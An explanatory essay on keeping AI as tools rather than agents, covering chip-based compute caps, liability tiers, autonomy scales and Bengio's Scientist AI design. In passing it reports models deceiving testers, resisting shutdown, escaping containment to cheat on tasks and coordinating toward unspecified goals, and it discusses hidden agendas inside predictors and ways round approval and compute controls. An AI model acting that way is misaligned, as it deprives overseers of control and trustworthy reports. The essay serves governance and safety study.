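# Keeping AI as a Tool Rather Than an Agent, and Enforcing the Limit Through Chips

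## What the proposal is and why it turns to chips

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that answers, predicts or designs for a person, who then decides what to do and does it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts with little human involvement. Since the early 2010s some researchers and campaigners have argued that the most powerful AI systems should remain tools. A recent version of the proposal adds that governments would enforce this limit by restricting the specialised chips on which AI runs, partly by law and partly through functions inside the chips.

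A route planner is the usual example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, which the driver can take or ignore, or ask for another. A self-driving car makes a similar calculation and then drives the route itself. The comparison goes back to an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless that person connects it to the car.

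The proposal's main advocates do not want to ban self-driving cars. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, counts autonomous driving among the benefits of tool AI, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would leave self-driving cars under roughly the rules they already face. These cars act by themselves but can only drive. Aguirre worries about systems that combine autonomy with generality (the ability to turn to almost any task) and with intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. He calls that combination artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and anything beyond it superintelligence.

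Aguirre argues that developers do not know how to make such a system reliably care about what people want. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown, so a competent system will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, much as companies pursuing profit acquire political influence. People would also struggle to supervise it, he says, like a chief executive whose entire staff works at a hundred times his speed. Competition would push firms and armies to hand over decisions anyway, because their rivals had done so. He regards loss of control over a superintelligence as close to a mathematical certainty, but his evidence does not support a claim that strong. That evidence consists of theoretical arguments and evaluations in which existing models deceived their testers or tried to evade shutdown under suitable conditions. The proposal depends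 only on the weaker claim that the risk is serious and that autonomy contributes much of it.

### From Google Maps to a limit on computation

Karnofsky made the case publicly a year after the emails. GiveWell had repeatedly been asked to evaluate the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to work out goals that a vastly superhuman AI could safely pursue. In Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the design. He proposed instead building a system with no goal. The *Tool AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the critique, credits him with coining the term.

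Karnofsky described the difference as two short sets of instructions. An agent calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D, and then executes A. A tool does the same calculation but reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought they could do so in nearly all existing software. A tool might misread a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, since it does not pursue an outcome.

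This claim is about trickery by the machine, and it offers no protection against misuse by the user. In the emails, Karnofsky had conceded that a sufficiently good tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. Tallinn had objected that a trivial "master" program would turn the tool into an agent by calling it repeatedly. Karnofsky later gave the tool-agent distinction less weight in one respect. In Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that the distinction was likely one of them. He dropped that guess after getting to know the field.

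The idea returned in October 2024, when the MIT researcher Max Tegmark criticised the "entente" strategy set out by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Under that strategy, democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and use their lead to bring other countries into their coalition. Tegmark called this a suicide race. He argued that AI companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. He proposed that countries instead develop tool AI as fast as they can under national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft, and that AGI wait until its developers can give a quantitative guarantee of safety. He expected countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and to harmonise them afterwards.

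Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This differs considerably from Karnofsky's definition, which depended on what a program does with its answer. Under Tegmark's definition, a machine may act as long as people can control it. Tegmark also leaves enforcement to regulators, and his essay mentions chips only as something the entente would withhold from rivals.

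Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, joined tool AI to hardware in March 2025. His plan has four parts:

- compute accounting, under which developers measure and report the computation that goes into training and running their models;
- compute caps, or hard ceilings on that computation, with chips helping to enforce them;
- liability, at its strictest for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable;
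- safety regulation, with requirements that rise with a system's capability and risk.

Only the legal measures in this list explicitly mention autonomy. A developer could avoid the strictest liability by showing that its system is passive, and a court or regulator would judge the claim. The accounting and the caps apply to any sufficiently large system, whether or not it is autonomous.

### Chips, operations and signatures

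Modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as a reply. Training produces the weights. A computer runs the network on data, scores the output, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses the same kind of arithmetic without the adjustments.

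An AI chip is a processor specialised for that arithmetic. Many are graphics processors, or GPUs, which researchers began to use for neural networks around 2010. A cluster is a group of AI chips with connections fast enough for them to work as a single computer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen. This difference matters for any attempt to control agents through hardware.

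Every proposal uses two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and total FLOP measures the amount of computation. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations per second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips together perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, they would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. That total is at the lower end of his early-2025 estimate for training models like those behind ChatGPT. A cap on total FLOP therefore limits what a developer can train, while a cap on FLOP/s limits how fast a model can run. A chip can perform several times as many operations per second when the numbers have fewer digits, so a law would have to specify the precision before anyone could tell whether a company had exceeded a limit.

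For a chip to enforce anything, it needs instructions that its owner cannot simply overwrite. Some of these would sit in firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls basic functions such as clock speed and connections, underneath whatever programs the owner installs. The protection comes from a digital signature, which works like this:

1. An authority creates two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret, and the manufacturer builds the public key into each chip.
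2. To issue an instruction, say permission to run for another month, the authority combines the message with the private key. The result is a further number, the signature, which travels with the message.
3. The chip runs a mathematical test on the message, the signature and the public key. The test succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the message is unaltered. Otherwise the chip discards the instruction.

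Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one, so a person who takes the chip apart and reads the public key still cannot forge a permission. A chip with its own private key can also sign statements about its identity or the software it is running, which engineers call attestation. Aguirre points out that most modern phones already contain such hardware, which lets them accept only approved operating systems and lets their owners lock them after a theft. A valid signature shows where a message came from and that it arrived intact, but it is no evidence that the approved software is harmless.

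### Why advocates chose hardware

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, give the general argument for governing AI through computation. More computation has reliably produced more capable AI. The amount that developers used for notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can easily copy them once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is a file, so it can leak in the same way. A chip, by contrast, can't be downloaded, only one company can use it at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect it.

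Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. By the same paper's calculation, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite pictures may show the building, but they do not show which models are running inside or whether the machines are doing AI work.

Advanced AI chips also depend on a small number of suppliers. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90 per cent, but that figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers five designers that together account for most of the world's AI computing power: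 Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Huawei is Chinese, so rules for American designers and their suppliers would not reach every advanced chip.

The database gives some idea of how well chips can be counted in practice. It converts each chip model into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations it can perform per second. On this measure, Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025 and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total. Estimates for a single user are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.7 million at that date, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Outsiders made these estimates from financial filings, power figures and press reports, and a regulator with the right to demand records should do considerably better.

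Aguirre writes that large amounts of computation, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and difficult to produce, but that a chip, unlike uranium, can have a lock built in. A government could then control both who buys the hardware and what happens to it after the sale.

### Operations and goals

The main difficulty is that Karnofsky's instructions for a tool and for an agent share their first step, the search for the best action, which requires the heavy arithmetic. They differ only in the second step, where a little ordinary code either displays the result or carries it out. In current systems that code is part of the scaffold, the software around a model that feeds its outputs back to it and connects it to programs, files or the internet. An AI chip performs the same multiplications whether the resulting text appears on a screen or goes to a scaffold that executes it as a command.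 The scaffold needs little computation and can run on an ordinary processor.

The amount of computation is also a poor guide to whether a system is a tool or an agent. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP to answer each question in a set of puzzles. A bot that bids in auctions, one of his examples of an autonomous system, needs hardly any. A thousand people who each ask a chatbot one question can put the same load on a data centre as one agent that takes a thousand steps.

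Limits on computation would still constrain agents as well as other AI systems, since a smaller model plans less well and a slower one gives people more time to intervene. But Sastry and colleagues concede that such limits work better on the development of models than on small-scale use, because a single copy runs on few chips and its weights are easy to pass on. Much of what makes a model an agent is added after development, when somebody connects it to a scaffold. They mention a similar problem in arms control, where an autonomous weapon can look and behave just like one under human control, and inspectors have no obvious way to tell them apart.

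Aguirre himself calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and he doubts that a cap on computation would prevent a dangerous AGI unless the cap were quite low. His plan therefore relies on liability law and regulation to address autonomy. Chips could enforce the tool limit more directly if they ran only software that an authority had approved as a tool, but the authority would first need a definition of a tool that it could apply to a real system.

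## Where the line between a tool and an agent would be drawn

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent that a law could use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the word can cover a program that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps and one that changes its behaviour over time. Companies also define it differently. OpenAI emphasises that the system completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Aguirre grades systems separately on autonomy, generality and intelligence rather than drawing a single line, and reserves the heaviest duties for those that are strong in all three.

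### Three properties and five tiers

Autonomy means independence of action. A system is highly autonomous if, without significant human oversight, it can perform, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world. Aguirre's examples are self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. Image classifiers do not qualify, and in his view neither does OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

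A system is strongly general if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this definition, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play many different games, but self-driving cars and AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, do not.

Intelligence here means competence. A system counts as highly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, but a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 meet this standard, while GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

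The number of strong properties a system has determines its risk tier, and each tier carries duties before training and before deployment. Several tiers require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No duties | No duties |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No duties | Duties that depend on risk and use, possibly including a safety case |
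| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit, and requirements for cybersecurity, control, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
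| RT-4 | Above either cap on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

National authorities would have to approve the safety cases in each country where people can use the system. Audits for tier RT-2 include attacks by testers, some with access to the system's internals and some without. The prohibition in RT-4 lasts until governments agree internationally to lift the cap.

The plan does not ban agents. A trading bot that can only trade might need only a safety case. Aguirre lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among his examples of tool AI, so he uses the term for much more than systems that leave every action to a person. The table also permits AGI, in tier RT-3, but only if the developer can guarantee that the risk stays within bounds. Aguirre thinks nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so this requirement would effectively ban AGI for now.

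### Strict liability and the ways out of it

Regulators take years to set up, and Aguirre wants liability law to discourage dangerous systems in the meantime. Ordinary liability requires an injured person to show that a company was at fault, while strict liability makes the company pay for the harm however careful it was. If the liability is also joint and several, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, such as the system's developer or operator, and those parties must divide the cost among themselves.

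The law would class training or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as abnormally dangerous, and both rules would apply to anyone who does so. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order training or operation to stop before any harm occurred.

A developer could return to ordinary liability through a safe harbour, a legal exemption for systems that meet a stated condition. Any one of these conditions would be enough:

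- the system is small, with training computation and running speed at least ten times below the caps;
- it is weak, which means roughly that it falls below human experts at its intended tasks;
- it is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited scope for which its developer specifically designed and trained it;
- it is passive, which means that even after modest modification it has very little ability to act or to carry out complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement and control;
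- its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

To exempt a small system, the developer only needs to provide credible estimates of its computation. The other exemptions require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. The policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, "How to not build AGI", gives three examples of exempt systems. A capable but limited personal assistant would be exempt as weak, even though it is general and autonomous. A self-driving car would be exempt as narrow, and a highly capable general system that cannot act independently would be exempt as passive.

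The exemption for small systems does not depend on any of the three properties. The highest threshold Aguirre allows equals the top of his early-2025 estimate for training models like those behind ChatGPT. If legislators chose that threshold, an agent built on such a model could escape strict liability, provided it also ran slowly enough. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm, and expects regulation to take over, with the safe harbours becoming lighter regulatory regimes.

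### Other ways to grade autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would draw a single line near the top of the autonomy scale and leave generality and intelligence out of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade a system by how much of its program the model controls:

1. In a simple processor, the program prints whatever the model produces.
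2. In a router, the model's output selects one of several paths that a programmer has written.
3. In a tool call, the model chooses a function and the inputs to it.
4. In a multi-step agent, the model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. In a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it.

They object only to the last level, at which a model writes and runs its own code. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the system can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. Code that the model writes itself can open security holes that no developer foresaw.

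This argument comes from a review of products and research in which the authors sorted benefits and risks under headings such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep a person in the decision, but it is weak evidence that the line belongs between the fourth and fifth levels, because the computers involved were not writing their own code.

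*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. A user who is an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. An observer can only watch the agent and press an emergency off-switch.

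The paper describes one agent at all five levels of autonomy. The model, tools and computer stay the same, as does the user's request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. When the user is an observer, the agent finds the literature, downloads data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report. The paper concludes that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Scales of autonomy are old in engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment.

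A limit based on the user-role scale could fail to keep people in charge, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. A program that issued one command after another to agents at the lowest level would count as their operator, and each agent would keep its low rating even though no person was directing anything. The limit would therefore miss Tallinn's "master" program. A regulator could fix this by requiring that the user be human and by rating the whole arrangement rather than its parts.

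Scales based on approval are also a poor measure of the damage an action can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore separates autonomy, meaning who must approve an action, from agency, meaning how far the system can reach. Reversibility belongs under agency, since approving an action does not make it possible to undo. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a software repository with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Both might act without approval, but programmers can easily restore the earlier version of the software, while the effects of the commands to the chemical process are not easy to undo.

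Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, generality, the complexity of their goals, and efficacy, meaning their power to change their surroundings. They regard full autonomy as undesirable unless developers wholly contain the system's effects, robustly align it and significantly limit what it can do, because whoever is in charge of a fully autonomous system loses control of it. Their profiles also count a system's influence on people, which the other scales miss. They give a stand-alone chatbot 2 out of 5 for efficacy, even though it can take no action online, because its answers influence what people think and decide.

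A more basic objection is that no current AI system is an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI is a tool because an agent must act with forethought, intention and the ability to reflect on itself, which machines cannot currently do. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that software has agency in the philosophical sense, but they still grade it by autonomy. This is the right approach for a legal limit, because a program can empty a bank account whether or not it has intentions, and a ban on agents as Margaryan defines them would currently forbid nothing.

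### Five systems under four schemes

The table applies four of these schemes to five systems. Aguirre himself classifies GPT-4, AlphaFold and self-driving vehicles, at least in part, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a chatbot and a Waymo car. The other entries follow from the published definitions, and some are debatable. Both coding assistants are assumed to run on a general model that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks.

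| System | Aguirre: risk tier | Mitchell and colleagues: program control | Feng and colleagues: user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without outside access | RT-1 for GPT-4, RT-2 for an expert-level model, RT-3 if a scaffold is easy to add | Simple processor | Operator | 2 |
| Protein-structure predictor | RT-1 | Simple processor | None, since it takes no actions | 1 |
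| Self-driving car | RT-1, or RT-2 if it drives as well as an expert | Multi-step agent | Observer, or approver if it can ask for help | 4 |
| Coding assistant that asks before each step | RT-2 as used, RT-3 if approvals are easy to switch off | Unclear | Operator or approver | 2 |
| The same assistant with approvals off | RT-3 | Fully autonomous agent | Approver or observer | 3 or 4 |

The protein predictor is at or near the bottom of every scheme, but the rankings differ for the car. It scores high on scales that measure how little a person does. On the program-control scale, it ranks below a coding assistant that runs its own scripts, because the car chooses among functions that its developers wrote. Aguirre puts it in a low tier because it can only drive. But a car that drives as well as an expert is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, which places it in tier RT-2, and that tier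 would require registration and independent audits. This fits poorly with his statement that self-driving cars would simply remain under their existing regulation.

The two coding assistants are the hardest pair to classify because they differ in only one setting. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user of the assistant that asks before each step is an operator if the user plans the work. If the assistant makes the plan and the user just clicks "yes", the user is much closer to an approver, however often the assistant asks. Mitchell and colleagues leave the same case open. Their list of levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, but in the text they object to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", and a compulsory approval might count as such a constraint.

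The approval setting matters most in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which has six levels, from a system that answers prompts to a swarm of agents. A system's level depends on which rights it exercises without a human at the moment of action. The right to use tools begins at level three and the right to act at level four. An assistant that waits for permission exercises neither right on its own, but turning approvals off lets it exercise both and moves it to level four or higher.

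Many people switch approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, its coding assistant. *The human in the loop illusion*, an account of the findings in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passes 40 per cent by the time they reach 750 sessions. A system that counts as a tool when it is sold may therefore be an agent for much of the time it is in use.

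Developers can also change whether an assistant asks for approval by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced such a change for most of the company's plans. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. If that result holds elsewhere, the change makes the assistant safer but also less of a tool, because no person decides on each action. Feng and colleagues raise the related worry that a person can rubber-stamp requests without reading them and still satisfy a rule that requires approval.

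### What "can easily be made to" would require

Under Aguirre's plan, switching off an assistant's approvals may not change its tier, because the assistant already counts as strong in autonomy if somebody can easily make it work alone. The plan therefore classifies a system by what it could become rather than by how people use it. This is necessary because duties in tiers RT-2 and RT-3 begin before training, when there is no scaffold or approval setting for an official to inspect. A rule based only on use would also let a developer release an expert-level chatbot under RT-2 and leave its customers to add the scaffold.

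The phrase is hard to apply even to his own example, GPT-4. He describes it as weak in autonomy, but notes in a table elsewhere in the essay that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". A wrapper is the same thing as a scaffold, and experimenters have built many of them.

A calculation in one of the essay's footnotes may reconcile the two statements. If a task has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. At 90 per cent per step the chance falls to 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent it rises to 82 per cent. (This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected.) Anybody could put GPT-4 into a loop, but on a long task the loop would usually fail. Aguirre similarly says that general systems have remained tool-like largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complex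 actions.

If this is right, autonomy and intelligence are less separate than the scheme implies. Putting a better model in the same wrapper can move the system from weak to strong autonomy without anyone designing it to act. An expert-level general model would then tend to fall into tier RT-3 unless its construction kept it from acting.

A regulator would have to define "easily" with a test procedure. The procedure would specify who modifies the system, how much time and money they have, and whether they may retrain the model or only connect it to other software. It would also specify a set of tasks and the success rate that counts as passing.

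Feng and colleagues propose part of such a procedure. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without user help. If it reaches the required success rate, they assign it the highest level of autonomy. If not, they repeat the tasks with user approvals, then with user consultation, and so on until it passes. An assistant that always waits for permission would stall in the first run and receive a lower level. However, the evaluators test the system as delivered and do not try to turn off its permission requests.

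The same paper proposes certificates to deal with later changes. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after any change to the model, the tools or the agent's environment. This could work for a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but it would not stop a customer who has a copy of the model from adding a scaffold without telling anyone.

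To apply Aguirre's phrase, evaluators would have to turn off approvals, add an ordinary scaffold and supply tools themselves before the unassisted run. Success would settle the question, but failure would show only that one team did not manage it within its budget, and a better scaffold a year later could reverse the result. The regulator would therefore need to repeat the test from time to time, even if the model had not changed.

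The safe harbour for passive systems is even more demanding, because the developer has to show that the system's ability to act remains very limited even after modest modification. The limitation would therefore have to lie in the model itself or in a part of the system that users cannot easily replace. An approval prompt or the lack of an internet connection would not be enough, since another programmer could remove the prompt or add a connection.

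## How a capable system can be built so that it does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, one of the most detailed designs for a capable AI system that does not act. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system.

The design starts from three ingredients of agency, and Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no affordances,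 because it can only return probabilities. Removing either goals or affordances should be enough in theory, but both come in degrees, so the designers restrict both.

### Explanations in, probabilities out

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, takes in observations and puts out theories that could explain them. A theory here is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, linked as causes and effects. The world model keeps many theories at once and weights them by Bayes' rule:

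weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability the theory gives to the observations

The first factor favours short theories, so ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024. The second favours theories that fit the data.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories explain a disease equally well, one based on an overactive enzyme and the other on a faulty receptor. A molecule that blocks the enzyme has a 60 per cent chance of helping if the first theory is right and a 5 per cent chance if the second is. The machine should output 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 32.5 per cent. A neural network with ordinary training could use only the enzyme theory and output 60 per cent, because its training does not penalise it for leaving out an equally good explanation.

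Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large neural network, which can learn from games that a computer generates using the rules. Similarly, a compact world model could generate as many simulated cases as the developers' budget allows, and the inference machine would learn from them.

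A language model also outputs probabilities, but of words. When asked about a contested claim, it estimates what a person would write next, which may be false because people lie and make mistakes. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

### Training on a fixed record

The training plan became more specific in the summer of 2026, when LawZero published a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a single predictor that works roughly as follows:

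1. Software sorts the source material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards goes in as a fact about what the society wrote.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could account for each record. If the record is a claim, one of these must be that the claim is true. Others might concern the author's motives.
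3. The predictor assigns probabilities to the hidden statements, and training adjusts its weights so that the probabilities fit the records and one another.
4. The data stay fixed throughout the run. Developers may record what happens after people use the system, but only as data for a later run, and they may not choose between versions of the predictor by looking at those effects.

The safety argument depends on the fourth rule, consequence invariance. Most chatbots today are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries answers or actions and training strengthens those that score highly. If the score depends on how people react, training favours answers that get a high-scoring reaction, whether or not they are true.

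The 2025 plan relies on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for the world model. These learn to sample items with probability proportional to a score, whereas reinforcement learning would look for the highest-scoring item. A theory with twice the score of another should turn up twice as often, so less likely theories still appear. Researchers have used GFlowNets to sample causal theories from data, but only in particular domains and with theories short enough for much smaller networks than leading AI systems use. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale Scientist AI would need.

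Other parts are less developed. The 2026 paper states what the sorting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also assume that a predictor trained mostly on records of what people said will give sensible answers when asked what is true, even in fields with few direct measurements. They describe this as a premise for experiments to validate. Their claim that the predictor becomes more accurate with more computation is a mathematical result about what happens as computation grows without bound, and it does not establish how much is enough.

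### Whether a predictor could hide a goal

In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He and his colleagues trace unwanted goals to imitation of people and rewards for outcomes, both of which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

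As a further safeguard in the 2025 plan, the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a long-term project from one to the next. Each consistent question also has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system can give only that answer. But if a question's premise has probability zero, the conditional probability is undefined and any number would do. The system should therefore reject such questions, and also those with very improbable premises if a wrong answer could do harm.

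One worry is that predicting people well means predicting their plans, which may itself require planning. A network that forecasts a chess master's moves, for example, needs something like chess analysis inside it. Language models already plan a little. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to it, and that the line changed when researchers suppressed the word inside the network. The finding makes planning inside a predictor hard to dismiss, but it doesn't settle what a pure predictor would contain, because Anthropic had also trained that model as an assistant.

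Bengio and colleagues accept that Scientist AI would model planning and deception, but they distinguish working out what an agent would do from choosing an answer for its effects. In 2025 they argued that a theory with a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, which exponentially reduces the weight the system gives it, and that computing a takeover plan would use up capacity the network needs for accurate predictions. The first argument applies to the theories the system states, so it seems weaker to the extent that the danger is a planner in the weights of the network that evaluates them.

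The 2026 paper deals with the network directly. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would carry a risk of a specified harm above a set threshold. The central theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous in every group, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

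Those figures are only illustrative, and the theorem sets neither number. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the case for safety depends on the arguments that both are small. R should be small because serious harm would take many false safety judgements that fit together, or a few enormous errors, and random weights would rarely produce such a pattern. C should be small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

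The argument about C is the most doubtful. If planning machinery helps to predict people, training will favour it. Whether it would then bias the predictor's own answers towards some outcome is an empirical question, which cannot be settled by a proof that starts by limiting C. Researchers could look for evidence by training predictors of increasing size and checking whether their errors on safety questions form a pattern that would serve a goal.

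The Explainer gives some protection because its answers depend on stated reasons, which makes them easier to inspect. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might encode beliefs that don't appear in its stated reasons. They also exclude harms from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors. Nor does their argument cover harms that need only one modest error, such as passing a single piece of malicious code. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the chance of training a dangerous system extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", and the claim depends mostly on those conditions.

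### When an answer changes the outcome

Even a predictor without goals can influence the world through the people who read its forecasts. Suppose investors read that a drug has a 5 per cent chance of approval. They withdraw, the trials stop and the forecast looks right. If they had read 60 per cent, they might have paid for trials that gave the drug a 60 per cent chance. Either forecast can become accurate once investors read it, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over the other.

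The 2025 plan would avoid this by asking the predictor how likely approval would be if nobody saw the forecast. The predictor then has no influence to take into account. The drawback is that investors do see the forecast, so it describes a situation different from theirs. A second copy of the system could check whether releasing the answer would do harm.

In the 2026 version, the predictor treats publication as an event and calculates what would follow from publishing each possible number. If several forecasts would each prove accurate if published, the scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the safer one. This takes the choice out of the neural network, which seems a real improvement, but somebody still has to choose the rules, and a rule that picks the safer of two self-fulfilling forecasts expresses a preference about the future. Both solutions remain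 theoretical and deal mainly with the number, while a written explanation gives a system more room to persuade.

### The guardrail and LawZero's progress

LawZero's first application would be a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. The predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action would break a safety rule under at least one of several plausible readings. If that probability exceeds a limit set in advance, the guardrail blocks the action.

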